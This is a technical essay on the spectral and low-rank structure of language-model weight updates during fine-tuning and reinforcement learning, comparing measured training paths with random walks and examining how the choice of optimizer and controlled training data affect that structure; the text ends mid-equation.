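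A stricter baseline would keep the real inputs and replace only the errors with random ones. If the real update were more concentrated than this baseline, the difference must come from structure in the errors or in how the optimizer accumulates them. This baseline still would not separate learning from implicit bias, because both can produce such structure. Separating them requires runs that change only the optimizer or only the content of the training data.

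## Low-rank training paths and the random-walk comparison

A random walk looks low-dimensional, even though its steps are unrelated. Several groups have found that reinforcement learning moves a language model's weights mostly along one direction, and they take this as a sign of simple structure. Most of their measurements are close to what a random walk would give. The best evidence that these paths are not random is that extending one beyond the observed steps can improve the model. Such an improvement requires a steady drift, which can have more than one cause.

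### From checkpoints to a trajectory matrix

Suppose training adds the 2 × 2 identity matrix to a weight matrix at each of three steps. Flattening the updates *I*, 2*I* and 3*I* and stacking them as rows gives the trajectory matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\2&0&0&2\\3&0&0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 1), so the trajectory rank is 1. The final update, 3*I*, has rank 2, and the same path in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would end in an update of rank 4,096. The rank of ΔW depends on how its entries are arranged in rows and columns, and flattening discards that arrangement.

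Conversely, ΔW has rank one if the gradients at all steps share one input vector, even if the training path bends in many directions. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) considers this case for an output layer.

The singular value decomposition of *M* gives the main directions of the path and, for each step, how far the weights have moved along each direction. A direction's share of the path is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Some researchers first centre the path by subtracting its average position from every row, while others measure every position from the starting weights. This choice changes the shares considerably.

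### Predicting later weights from early ones

Wei and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, and saved the weights at every step. They did not centre the paths. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the first direction alone preserves nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The coefficient along that direction grew almost linearly, and for most matrices a fitted line accounts for more than 98% of its variation (R² > 0.98).

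Their method, RELEX, finds the first direction from a short initial period of training, fits a line to its coefficient and extends the line to later steps. The table gives MATH scores in percent. RELEX used the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest. The last column gives scores for a simpler method that extends a line through two saved checkpoints without finding the first direction.

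| Model | Before training | After 500 steps | RELEX | Line through two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |

Much of this gain comes early. RELEX's prediction for step 100, made from the first 75 steps, scores 67.8% on the smallest model. Extending the line to step 500 adds 3.8 points on that model, and 6.0 and 3.3 points on the other two. Only these later gains, between a sixth and just over a quarter of the total, are evidence that the path continues in a useful direction.

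Related methods use a different notion of rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao et al., 2025) decomposes ΔW itself at each checkpoint, keeps its strongest singular direction and scales that up to the size of the whole update. The paper's method, AlphaRL, fits a linear relationship between this direction's output vector and the model's accuracy, then predicts the vector for a higher accuracy. After 40% of training on Qwen3-8B-Base, its predictions came within 0.1 to 2.3 points of the fully trained models' average on six benchmarks. After 10%, they were 7 to 8 points short.

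The fits by Cai and colleagues had an average R² of 0.914, which measures how well the direction tracks accuracy, not training steps. Accuracy rises during training, and a random walk's distance from its start also grows steadily, so the two would be correlated even if the walk were unrelated to accuracy.

*Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also uses the strongest singular direction of ΔW, but trains with LoRA. The researchers fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted the later values worse than their average would have. They therefore use a nonlinear predictor. This result is consistent with the R² of 0.98, which measures how well a line fits steps already observed. A line can also fit the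 past steps of a random walk well even when its future steps are impossible to predict.

### Why a random walk looks low-dimensional

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a few directions hold most of the variation in a long random walk, provided the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Even a small weight matrix has hundreds of thousands of entries, so weight matrices easily meet this condition.

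In the random-walk comparison, each step has length one and a random direction independent of the other steps. In a high-dimensional space, independent steps are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of the positions after *s* and *t* steps is about the number of steps they share, min(*s*, *t*). The eigenvalues of the matrix of these inner products are the squared singular values of the trajectory matrix.

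For a long walk, let time run from 0 to 1. An eigenvector then becomes a function *f* that satisfies

$$\int_0^1\min(s,t)\,f(t)\,dt=\lambda f(s).$$

Differentiating twice gives $f''=-f/\lambda$, so the solutions are waves. The equation also requires *f* to be zero at the start and flat at the end, which leaves

$$f_k(s)=\sin\big((k-\tfrac12)\pi s\big),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{(k-\frac12)^2\pi^2}.$$

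The eigenvalues add up to $\int_0^1 t\,dt=1/2$. The largest is $4/\pi^2$, so the first direction's share is $8/\pi^2$, or 81%.

Centring changes the condition at the start, and the waves become $\cos(k\pi s)$ with eigenvalues $1/(k^2\pi^2)$. These add up to 1/6, which gives direction *k* a share of

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first direction now holds 61%, and the first two together hold 76%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove the formula for these shares and confirm it with a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also show that momentum leaves the shares unchanged in the limit of a long walk. The uncentred figures, and the comparisons below that use them, come from an original calculation for the same kind of walk.

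The coefficient along the first uncentred direction follows $\sin(\pi t/2)$, a quarter of a sine wave. It rises almost linearly and flattens towards the end. For a least-squares line,

$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(t,\sin\frac{\pi t}{2})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(t)\,\operatorname{Var}(\sin\frac{\pi t}{2})}=\frac{\left(\frac4{\pi^2}-\frac1\pi\right)^2}{\frac1{12}\left(\frac12-\frac4{\pi^2}\right)}\approx0.96.$$

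After centring, the coefficient follows half a cosine wave, and R² is even higher, at 0.99. Almost linear growth in the coefficient is therefore weak evidence of a consistent direction, because a random walk with no consistent direction also produces it.

### How close the measured paths are to a walk

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wei and colleagues compared the update that RELEX predicts from the first 75 steps with the real update at later steps. They also measured the cosine similarity between the real update and the first direction of the whole 500-step path, averaged over the weight matrices.

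| Measurement | Real training | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear fit | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
| Alignment of the prediction, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Alignment of the prediction, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted size ÷ real size, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Predicted size ÷ real size, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Alignment of the whole path's first direction, step 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

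A random walk closely reproduces most of these figures. The real alignment of the whole path's first direction was low at step 100 and peaked near step 400. Wei and colleagues attribute the low early value to noisy early updates, but the alignment in a random walk also starts lower and peaks about three quarters of the way through, even when the steps are equally noisy throughout.

The update also grows much like a random walk. Between steps 100 and 500, the predicted update grows roughly fivefold, but its size relative to the real update only about doubles, so the real update must have grown by a factor of roughly 2.2 to 2.3. A random walk's distance from its start increases with the square root of the number of steps, so it would grow by √5, or about 2.24. With steady drift, the distance would grow fivefold.

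Only the R² in the table suggests some drift. In a random walk with added drift, R² reaches 0.98 once the drift has moved the weights about two thirds as far as the random steps have. This assumes the random steps are independent and equal in size, which may not be true of real training steps.

The first direction's share of the variation is easy to misread without a random-walk comparison. In one MLP matrix, Wei and colleagues found that the first direction held 81.4% of the variation within the top five directions, but a random walk gives 84%.

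In *RISE*, Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026) found that the first direction held 68.2% of the training path for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and the first three held about 87% and 89%. They took the agreement between the two models as a sign of a general property of the training dynamics, but a random walk's shares don't depend on model size either. They measured positions from the starting weights. Measured that way, a random walk would have 81% in its first direction and 93% in its first three, so these training paths are less concentrated than a walk with no preferred direction.

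Steps that partly undo one another could explain a lower share. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measures this cancellation directly during the pretraining of OpenCoder. It compares how far three MLP matrices in one layer moved with how far independent steps of the same size would have taken them. Over 1,000 steps, the matrices moved 51 to 67% as far. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 65% as far early in training and 30% as far late in training. These weights moved less than a random walk would have, so steady drift in one direction did not dominate their path.

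Other networks show substantial drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 150,000 steps. The first principal component of its training path explained much more of the variance than it would in a random walk, especially near the end of training, while the remaining components generally matched a random walk. A random walk with a large constant drift has this spectrum because its first component aligns with the drift.

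### Steady drift and its possible causes

Better scores from extrapolation are stronger evidence of drift than the spectrum of the path. In a pure random walk, the first 75 steps contain no information about the next 425, and there is no reason to expect moving further in their direction to improve the model. The model did improve, so the early steps shared a useful component. This component can be small compared with the random motion, which may do little harm because it is spread over so many dimensions.

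Fits to individual weights also suggest drift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a separate line to each weight over the course of training. R² was mostly near 0.8 for reinforcement learning, but its median was 0.426 for supervised fine-tuning. Fitting a line to a one-dimensional random walk gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, a long-known result in econometrics, so by this measure only the supervised run resembles a random walk. Some of the runs may have been long enough for drift to stand out, since drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and random motion only with its square root.

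Drift may come from a learned structure. If the task requires one particular change and a single step achieves only a little of it, every gradient will point towards that change until it is complete. But drift also follows if the gradient is nearly constant for any other reason. Near the starting weights, the loss is approximately

$$L(W_0+\Delta W)\approx L(W_0)+\langle G,\Delta W\rangle ,$$

where *G* is the gradient at the start. Gradient descent then gives $\Delta W_t=-\eta tG$ after *t* steps, which is a straight path for every possible *G*. The gradient may have a few strong directions because of the task, or because the layer's inputs share a mean, or it may have no strong directions at all.

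The gradient is probably nearly constant in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the network is almost linear in its weights, the gradient stays close to a fixed direction as long as the weights have moved only a short way. The starting model's correct answers determine that direction.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested this assumption on released models. They replaced each fine-tuned model with a linear approximation around its base model and measured the KL divergence between the approximation's predictions and the fine-tuned model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. The size of the updates may account for much of this difference. A linear approximation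 works better for smaller updates, and Cai and colleagues found supervised updates to be one to two orders of magnitude larger than those from reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues argue that small updates are not the main reason for the straight paths. R² stayed above 0.7 when they raised the learning rate tenfold, and it also averaged above 0.7 among weights that changed by more than 5%. They attribute the straightness to noisy rewards, which in their view prevent the model from learning rare patterns and leave only a steady movement towards frequent ones. Adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.426 to as much as 0.58, although too much noise lowered it again. The noise gave the model nothing new to learn, so a straighter path need not mean that the model learned more, though it may mean that it learned something simpler.

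The limits of extrapolation don't settle which cause is at work either. RELEX's predictions for Qwen3-8B-Base from only the first 50 steps scored 86.2% at step 400 but 22.7% at step 1,000. A model would get worse if it had already completed the change it needed and was pushed further in the same direction, or if it had moved too far for its initial gradient to remain a good guide.

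## What changes when the optimizer changes

If the optimizer concentrates ΔW in a few directions, then switching optimizers while keeping the model and data the same should change how concentrated ΔW is. If the task is the cause, the strongest directions should stay much the same. Both could happen at once, because an optimizer can change the strengths of the directions without changing the directions. For a fair test, the runs should also reach about the same loss, since a difference in training progress alone may change the spectrum.

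Nobody seems to have published a comparison of ΔW across optimizers in full fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from pretraining studies that compared the weights *W* across optimizers, and from LoRA studies that measured ΔW but varied the learning rate or the objective instead.

### One step of SGD, Adam and Muon

At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights. The update therefore has the same rank and singular directions as the gradient, and its singular values are in the same proportions.

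Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each entry separately. It divides a running average of the entry's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the first step both averages contain a single gradient *g*, so the result is *g*/|*g*|, the sign of *g*. Later steps are less extreme, but *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) uses the sign of the gradient as a simple model of Adam throughout training.

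Taking signs keeps a rank-one matrix at rank one, because the sign of $u_iv_j$ is the sign of $u_i$ times the sign of $v_j$. It can raise a higher rank, however. Let the gradient's entry in row *i* and column *j* be $a_i+b_j$, with *a* = (1, 2, 3) and *b* = (−0.5, −1.5, −2.5):

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&-1.5\\1.5&0.5&-0.5\\2.5&1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

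*G* has rank two because it is the sum of a matrix with identical columns and a matrix with identical rows. The sign matrix has determinant 4, so its rank is three.

Muon works on the whole matrix. It averages recent gradients, keeps the average's singular directions and sets its singular values to about one, so $U\Sigma V^\top$ becomes $UV^\top$. A singular value of exactly zero stays at zero. The table shows the update each optimizer produces from *G*, leaving out the learning rate.

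| Optimizer | Singular values of the step | Rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.31, 1.81, 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Adam (first step) | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 44% |
| Muon | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 50% |

Real gradients rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so Muon normally takes a full-rank step from the start. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) note in *Spectrally Targeted Muon* that a common fast version leaves the step's singular values spread evenly between about 0.5 and 1.5. The stable rank of such a step is 48% of the maximum, compared with 25% for a square random matrix, so a single Muon step has the flatter spectrum.

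A direction's strength in the gradient is a poor guide to how far the weights should move along it. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused the pretraining of small language models at several points and split the averaged gradient into its singular directions. For each direction, they estimated which step size would lower the loss most on a fresh batch of text. The best step size was small for the strongest direction and several times larger for most of the others. SGD does the opposite, taking its longest steps along the strongest direction. Adam reduces this imbalance without removing it, and Muon makes all the steps equally long. When an update is strongest in the same directions as the gradient, that pattern therefore partly reflects the choice of optimizer.

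### How the steps add up

Steps with flat spectra can add up to a ΔW whose spectrum is not flat. In a single linear layer with linearly independent training inputs, only one ΔW removes all the training errors without changing the output for inputs orthogonal to the training inputs. Gradient descent reaches this ΔW. Muon also leaves the output for those orthogonal inputs unchanged, so if it removes all the errors, it must reach the same ΔW, with the same spectrum.

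The two optimizers reach the same final update and differ only in the path they take to it. Suppose a layer has to change by 5 along one singular direction and by 1 along another, and its inputs are equally strong in all directions. Gradient descent closes both gaps at the same relative speed, so the stronger direction holds 96% of the update's energy throughout training. Muon with steps of 0.1 moves equally far along both, so after ten steps each has changed by 1 and holds half the energy. The weaker direction is then complete, while the stronger one keeps growing until it reaches 5 after 50 steps and holds 96% of the energy, as it does under gradient descent. A comparison after ten steps would show a large difference between the optimizers, but this difference disappears with longer training.

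Muon can build a concentrated update even from noisy, perfectly flat steps. Suppose 100 Muon steps in an 896 × 896 matrix share one singular direction, while the other 895 directions are random each time. The shared direction reaches strength 100 and energy 10,000. The random directions have a total energy of 89,500, but they rarely line up, so none of the resulting directions is much stronger than 20. The update has a stable rank of about 10, compared with about 224 if every direction were random.

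No direction is stronger than another within a Muon step, so a dominant direction in ΔW would have to come from persistence across steps. Muon runs would therefore rule out unequal strengths within a step as the source of concentration, but they would not show what caused the persistence. The cause might be the task or a mean shared by the layer's inputs, which also stays nearly constant during training.

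Adam can reach a different final update than gradient descent, even in a single linear layer. Qu and colleagues prove this for one training example with input *x* and target output *y*, starting from zero weights and using ever smaller steps. Sign descent, their model of Adam, converges to $y\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top/\|x\|_1$, where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Muon converges to $yx^\top/\|x\|_2^2$, as gradient descent does. The same formulas give ΔW in fine-tuning, with the initial error in place of *y*.

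For example, suppose the input is (10, 1, 1, 1) and the output needs a correction of 1. Sign descent changes all four weights by 0.077, while Muon changes the first by 0.097 and the others by 0.0097. Both updates fit the example exactly and have rank one, but their input directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.64. Comparing only the singular values would miss this difference in direction, which is the optimizer's most important effect here.

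### Weights after pretraining

In language models trained from random weights, Muon leaves *W* less concentrated than AdamW (Adam with a form of weight decay) does. Goyal and Ramkumar trained a 12-layer NanoGPT-family model of width 768 on 0.8 billion tokens with each optimizer. AdamW lowered the entropy effective rank of the weight matrices much more than Muon did.

The attention output matrices in that experiment are the most relevant to ΔW because they started at zero, so the final matrix is the accumulated update. Under AdamW their effective rank rose slowly and was still rising when training ended. Goyal and Ramkumar explain that Adam has to build a matrix from many low-rank steps, while Muon can produce a full-rank one in a single step. Part of the difference between the optimizers may therefore be speed, as in the example with changes of 5 and 1.

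Goyal and Ramkumar also tested whether a flat spectrum explains why Muon works well. One variant of Muon left the few strongest directions of each step at their original, very small size and raised all the others to one. It kept the weights' effective rank as high as Muon's but ended with a slightly higher loss, 3.309 compared with 3.280. AdamW with learning-rate warmup reached 3.396 with a far lower effective rank. When they raised only the strongest directions, the loss was at best 3.425, even though those directions held up to 96% of the energy. They conclude that the flat spectrum is not the cause of the lower loss. The weak directions contain something useful, which fits the finding by Chaitanya and colleagues that directions below the noise edge agree with independently sampled gradients.

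Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, trained a 124-million-parameter NanoGPT model for 5,000 steps with Muon and with AdamW. In the attention input matrices, the nuclear rank, which is the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares (the total energy), was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW. The sums of singular values they report, 656 and 386, imply that the total energy differed by only about 10%, so the gap in nuclear rank comes from the shape of the spectrum rather than its size. But 58 is still far below the maximum of 768, so Muon's flat steps had added up to a matrix in which some directions were much stronger than others.

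These figures come from one run per optimizer. Both runs used the same learning rate, which may not suit both optimizers equally well because it produces steps of different sizes.

Beneventano and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare and found that the stable rank of its weights collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon gave the lower loss. In a vision transformer of similar size, trained on small photographs with the same budget, the stable rank did not collapse under either optimizer, and AdamW performed better. So AdamW does not always cause a collapse. Because both the data and parts of the model changed, the comparison can't show which of them prevented the collapse in the vision model.

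The higher rank under Muon also appears outside language models. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) covers three networks that classify 3D shapes and are built to respond consistently when a shape is rotated. In most layers of each network, the weights had higher stable and effective ranks under Muon than under Adam.

None of these comparisons matched the models' performance, but one by Qu and colleagues did. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter language models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned the runs to reach similar scores on a general benchmark. The query, key and value matrices still had a clearly higher stable rank under Muon. Two models can therefore be about equally capable even when their weights *W* have different spectra. This is only indirect evidence about ΔW, because fine-tuning starts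 from weights that already have structure and usually changes them much less than pretraining does.

### Learning rate, objective and the rank of LoRA updates

The best evidence on how training settings affect ΔW itself comes from LoRA. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight Llama and Qwen models on math problems. They used Adam, capped the rank at 16 and tried four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. They computed the entropy effective rank from squared singular values, which gives the strongest directions more weight than the usual version does.

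In supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of ΔW fell during training at the lowest and highest learning rates. At the two rates in between, 0.00005 and 0.0005, it began to rise after about 25 steps. Models that benefited from supervised training also scored best in this range. In reinforcement learning, the effective rank fell at every learning rate.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues moved from supervised to reinforcement learning in stages. Replacing the reference solutions with correct answers written by the model changed little. When they subtracted each problem's average reward from the reward of every answer, the effective rank fell at every learning rate, even though the answers were the same. If three of four answers are correct, for example, this subtraction changes the training weights from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. Generating new answers during training,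 as full reinforcement learning does, made little further difference.

The runs with and without subtraction used the same texts, optimizer and learning rates, so none of these explains the difference in concentration. But this doesn't make the concentration purely an artefact of training, because subtracting the average also changes what the model has to learn. With subtraction, wrong answers count against the model instead of being ignored.

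Liu and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model that uses SGD. In this model, steady progress on the task strengthens a few directions in proportion to the learning rate. Gradient noise spreads energy over the other directions in proportion to the square of the learning rate, so the spreading grows faster as the rate rises. Subtracting the average reward cancels much of what the answers to one problem have in common, but it also damps noise from directions unrelated to the task. This weakens the spreading more than the strengthening, so the update becomes more concentrated.

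An update can be concentrated in a few directions while those directions are still changing. At low learning rates, the 16 output directions of ΔW rotated faster in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Initializing *B* at zero made the output directions rotate more than the input directions, and initializing *A* at zero reversed this. Some of the apparent learning in the singular directions of a LoRA update therefore comes from how LoRA initializes its two matrices.

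Some researchers go further and credit LoRA's success to a low-rank bias in the optimization itself. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (2025), Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three text-classification tasks, with rank caps from 1 to the full layer width, and chose the best learning rate for each cap. The stable rank of ΔW grew much more slowly than the cap and stayed within a narrow range. Accuracy was good as long as the stable rank of *W* + ΔW stayed close to that of the original model, and declined beyond a threshold that depended on the task and model. They conclude that LoRA works because training keeps the update small, effectively low-rank and aligned with the pretrained weights.

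The stable rank can grow slowly without such a bias. Suppose the ideal update has singular values that decline as $1/\sqrt i$, and LoRA finds the best approximation to it at each rank cap $r$. The stable rank is then $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1r$, which is 2.7 for a cap of 8, 4.7 for a cap of 64 and only 7.2 for a cap of 768. The link with accuracy is also ambiguous, because overfitting could both lower the accuracy and raise the stable rank. Awofeso and colleagues kept the optimizer fixed, so their experiment can't separate the optimizer's effect from the task's.

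Qu and colleagues compared Muon and Adam in LoRA runs on Llama 2-7B. With a rank cap of 8, the two matrices *A* and *B* had stable ranks of about 6 to 7 under Muon and 3 to 5 under Adam. The stable rank of their product, ΔW = BA, can be different. Suppose each factor has a stable rank of 4, with one strong direction and seven equal weaker ones. If the factors' directions line up, their strengths multiply and the product has a stable rank of only 2.3. Muon probably also spreads the LoRA update more evenly across directions, but measuring the factors separately does not establish by how much.

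### Fine-tuning with AdamW and with Muon

In full fine-tuning, changing the optimizer changes both the size of the update and the result. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a model pretrained with AdamW, on three kinds of data and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy with Adam | Accuracy with Muon | Size of ΔW, Muon relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 61.7% | 57.4% | 2.37 |
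| Code | 35.6% | 34.4% | 2.44 |
| General instructions | 67.5% | 67.6% | 0.80 |

Only the last row compares the optimizers at nearly equal performance, and even there the two updates differed in size by a fifth. But an update's size doesn't show which directions were strong. In the other two rows, Muon moved the weights more than twice as far and got a worse result.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the optimizers used for pretraining and fine-tuning. Their experiments support this explanation, since each model they pretrained improved most when they fine-tuned it with the same optimizer. LoRA reduced the gap between the optimizers by 78% for the Adam-pretrained model and 39% for the Muon-pretrained one. They suggest that capping the rank limits how much a mismatched optimizer can damage the pretrained weights.

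Other experiments suggest that mismatch is not the full explanation. Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with Muon and then fine-tuned it on school-level math. The model solved 11.4% of problems in at least one of eight attempts after fine-tuning with AdamW, but only 8.1% with Muon, even though Muon was the matching optimizer. It solved 12.9% after fine-tuning with their own method, which raises each singular value of the gradient to a power *p* between 0, which gives Muon, and 1, which gives gradient descent.

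They argue that fine-tuning needs changes in only a few directions, and that the gradient's singular values help identify them. If so, the gradient's concentration in a few directions partly reflects the task, and Muon discards useful information by making all directions equally strong. The scores are consistent with this, but Muon could also do worse because it amplifies noise in the weak directions, which would hurt even if the strong directions had nothing to do with the task.

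Several groups already have runs that would allow a comparison at nearly equal loss. Dong and Sawin fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model with different values of *p*, and the final losses differed by at most 0.01. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) found that Muon reached a marginally lower loss than AdamW on four datasets from commercial customers, with no difference in judged task quality. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that small models pretrained with Muon showed nearly the same trade-off between learning math and forgetting earlier knowledge whether they were fine-tuned with Muon or AdamW.

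None of these reports compares the strongest directions of ΔW. The results so far leave little doubt that the optimizer affects the spectrum of *W*, and they make a similar effect on ΔW likely. But if two updates performed equally well and had different spectra, this would show only that the task does not fix the spectrum, since the strong directions could still be the same in both. For example, if two directions had strengths 10 and 8 after AdamW and 5 and 5 after Muon, the task might have determined the directions and the optimizer their strengths. Equal spectra would not show that the directions match either, because updates with unrelated directions can have the same singular values.

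Even if the two updates share directions, the task may not be the cause. Both runs process the same texts, so the inputs to each layer have similar means, and this alone could give the updates a common input direction. To attribute that direction to the task, researchers would also have to show that it disappears when they remove the task from the training data.

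## Fine-tuning with the task signal removed

Researchers can fine-tune a matched control with only the content under study removed. If the control's update is just as concentrated, the concentration is not evidence that the original model learned that content.

Suppose instruction tuning produces an update with a stable rank of 20 in a matrix where random numbers would give 200. If training on Wikipedia articles also gives 20, the gap to noise is not specific to instructions. If it gives 150, most of the gap depends on the instruction data. Even if the values are equal, the instruction run may have learned something the Wikipedia run did not, because two runs can learn different things and still produce equally concentrated updates.

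The result of such a control depends largely on what the model can still learn from the data. Wikipedia articles contain no instructions, but a model can learn plenty of other things from them, and it can learn which words are common even from text with its words in random order. It can also memorize random labels if it sees them often enough.

### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and shuffled words

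Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. Every run made three passes over about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen or 1.9 million for SmolLM2, using 8-bit AdamW with the same learning rate and no weight decay.

The runs used equal numbers of tokens but different numbers of steps. Each step used 16 texts, and Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 steps while the others took 1,840 to 2,090. Altaf's longer code runs took about as many steps as the instruction runs, which corrects for this difference. The table gives stable ranks as shares of the maximum.

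| Training text | Steps, Qwen | Training loss, Qwen | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,840 | 1.00 | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 2.23 | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Code, tokens matched | 680 | 1.11 | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Code, steps matched | 1,820 | 1.13 | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Shuffled words | 1,920 | 5.40 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Noise baseline | – | – | 43.6% | 35.4% |

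On Qwen, the token-matched runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code have nearly the same stable rank. The values differ by less than half a point, and repeating each run with a new seed and a new sample of data changed them by at most 0.14 points. The data mattered more on SmolLM2, where the three values are 0.5 to 1.4 points apart and a second seed changed them by at most 0.03, but the instruction update lies between the other two. So the training data does affect how concentrated the update is, but instruction tuning doesn't stand out from ordinary text.

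The remaining mismatch is that the instruction runs had fewer tokens to learn from, because they computed the loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token. More training made the code updates less concentrated, so an instruction update trained on the same number of tokens might be somewhat less concentrated too.

Training on shuffled words gave by far the most concentrated update on both models. The strongest direction held 9% of the update's energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2, compared with 4% and 10% for ordinary Wikipedia text. Altaf found the same ordering in every quarter of the network and every type of weight matrix. Short training can't explain the concentration, because the shuffled and ordinary runs took almost the same number of steps. On Qwen, their updates were also nearly the same size. Altaf did not repeat the shuffled runs with a second seed, but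 the difference from Wikipedia is more than 30 times the largest shift between seeds on either model.

### Why shuffled words might concentrate an update

Shuffled text gave the most concentrated update, although it contains the least to learn. The model can still learn from it how common each word is, and that the preceding words no longer help to predict the next one. That is a very simple change in behaviour, and it should produce a compact update if concentration reflects what a model learns. The result is therefore evidence against treating concentration as a sign of instruction following or rich content, but not against the more general idea that learning something simple gives a concentrated update.

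Altaf tested whether the shuffled-words update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words. For the last matrix of each MLP in Qwen, Altaf took the update's strongest output direction, used the model's output layer to convert it into score changes for all vocabulary tokens, and correlated these changes with the log of each token's frequency in the training data. Over the last third of the layers, the average correlation was 0.33 for shuffled words, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. Random directions exceed about 0.19 only 5% of the time.

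The correlation is highest for shuffled words, but it doesn't track concentration in the other runs. The instruction and Wikipedia runs have quite different correlations but nearly the same stable rank. Altaf concludes that alignment with word frequency is common in fine-tuning and does not explain why this update is special. The test is rough because it ignores what later layers do to the direction, so word frequency may still contribute.

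Other explanations are conjecture. One is that a pretrained model relies on context, which is misleading at nearly every word of shuffled text, so many tokens may produce the same correction, which is to rely on context less. The sum of corrections in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the sum of unrelated ones grows only with its square root. With about 2,800 tokens per step, a component shared by all the corrections would contribute about as much to the sum as the unrelated components, even if it were only 2% as long. Combined with the mean that a layer's inputs share, this would produce one strong direction in the gradient. If this is the cause, the direction should grow early in training and stop growing once the model no longer relies on context.

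The inputs may also become more alike. Without meaningful sentences, the activations of different tokens may differ less, so their mean would hold more of the energy. Comparing the mean's share of the energy on ordinary and shuffled text would test this directly.

Altaf's figures by depth fit both conjectures. In the first quarter of the network, the stable rank for shuffled words is about two thirds of that for ordinary Wikipedia text. In the third quarter, it is only about a third on both models. Later layers depend more on context, so a cause involving context should affect them more, but many other things also change with depth.

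### Preferences swapped at random

Preference training allows a cleaner control because researchers can remove the signal without changing the text. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. The control used the same pairs but switched which answer was marked as better in a random half of them, so the marks contained no information about which answer was better. Switching every pair would have taught the opposite preference just as consistently.

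The gradient shows what this removes. Let $d_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the better answer in pair *i*, minus that of the worse one. At the start of training, DPO moves the weights in proportion to $d_i$, and swapping the answers only reverses its sign. Write $d_i=m+n_i$, where *m* is what all pairs have in common and $n_i$ is specific to one pair. Over *N* pairs, the two runs then add up

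$$\sum_i d_i=Nm+\sum_i n_i,\qquad \sum_i s_i d_i=\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)m+\sum_i s_i n_i ,$$

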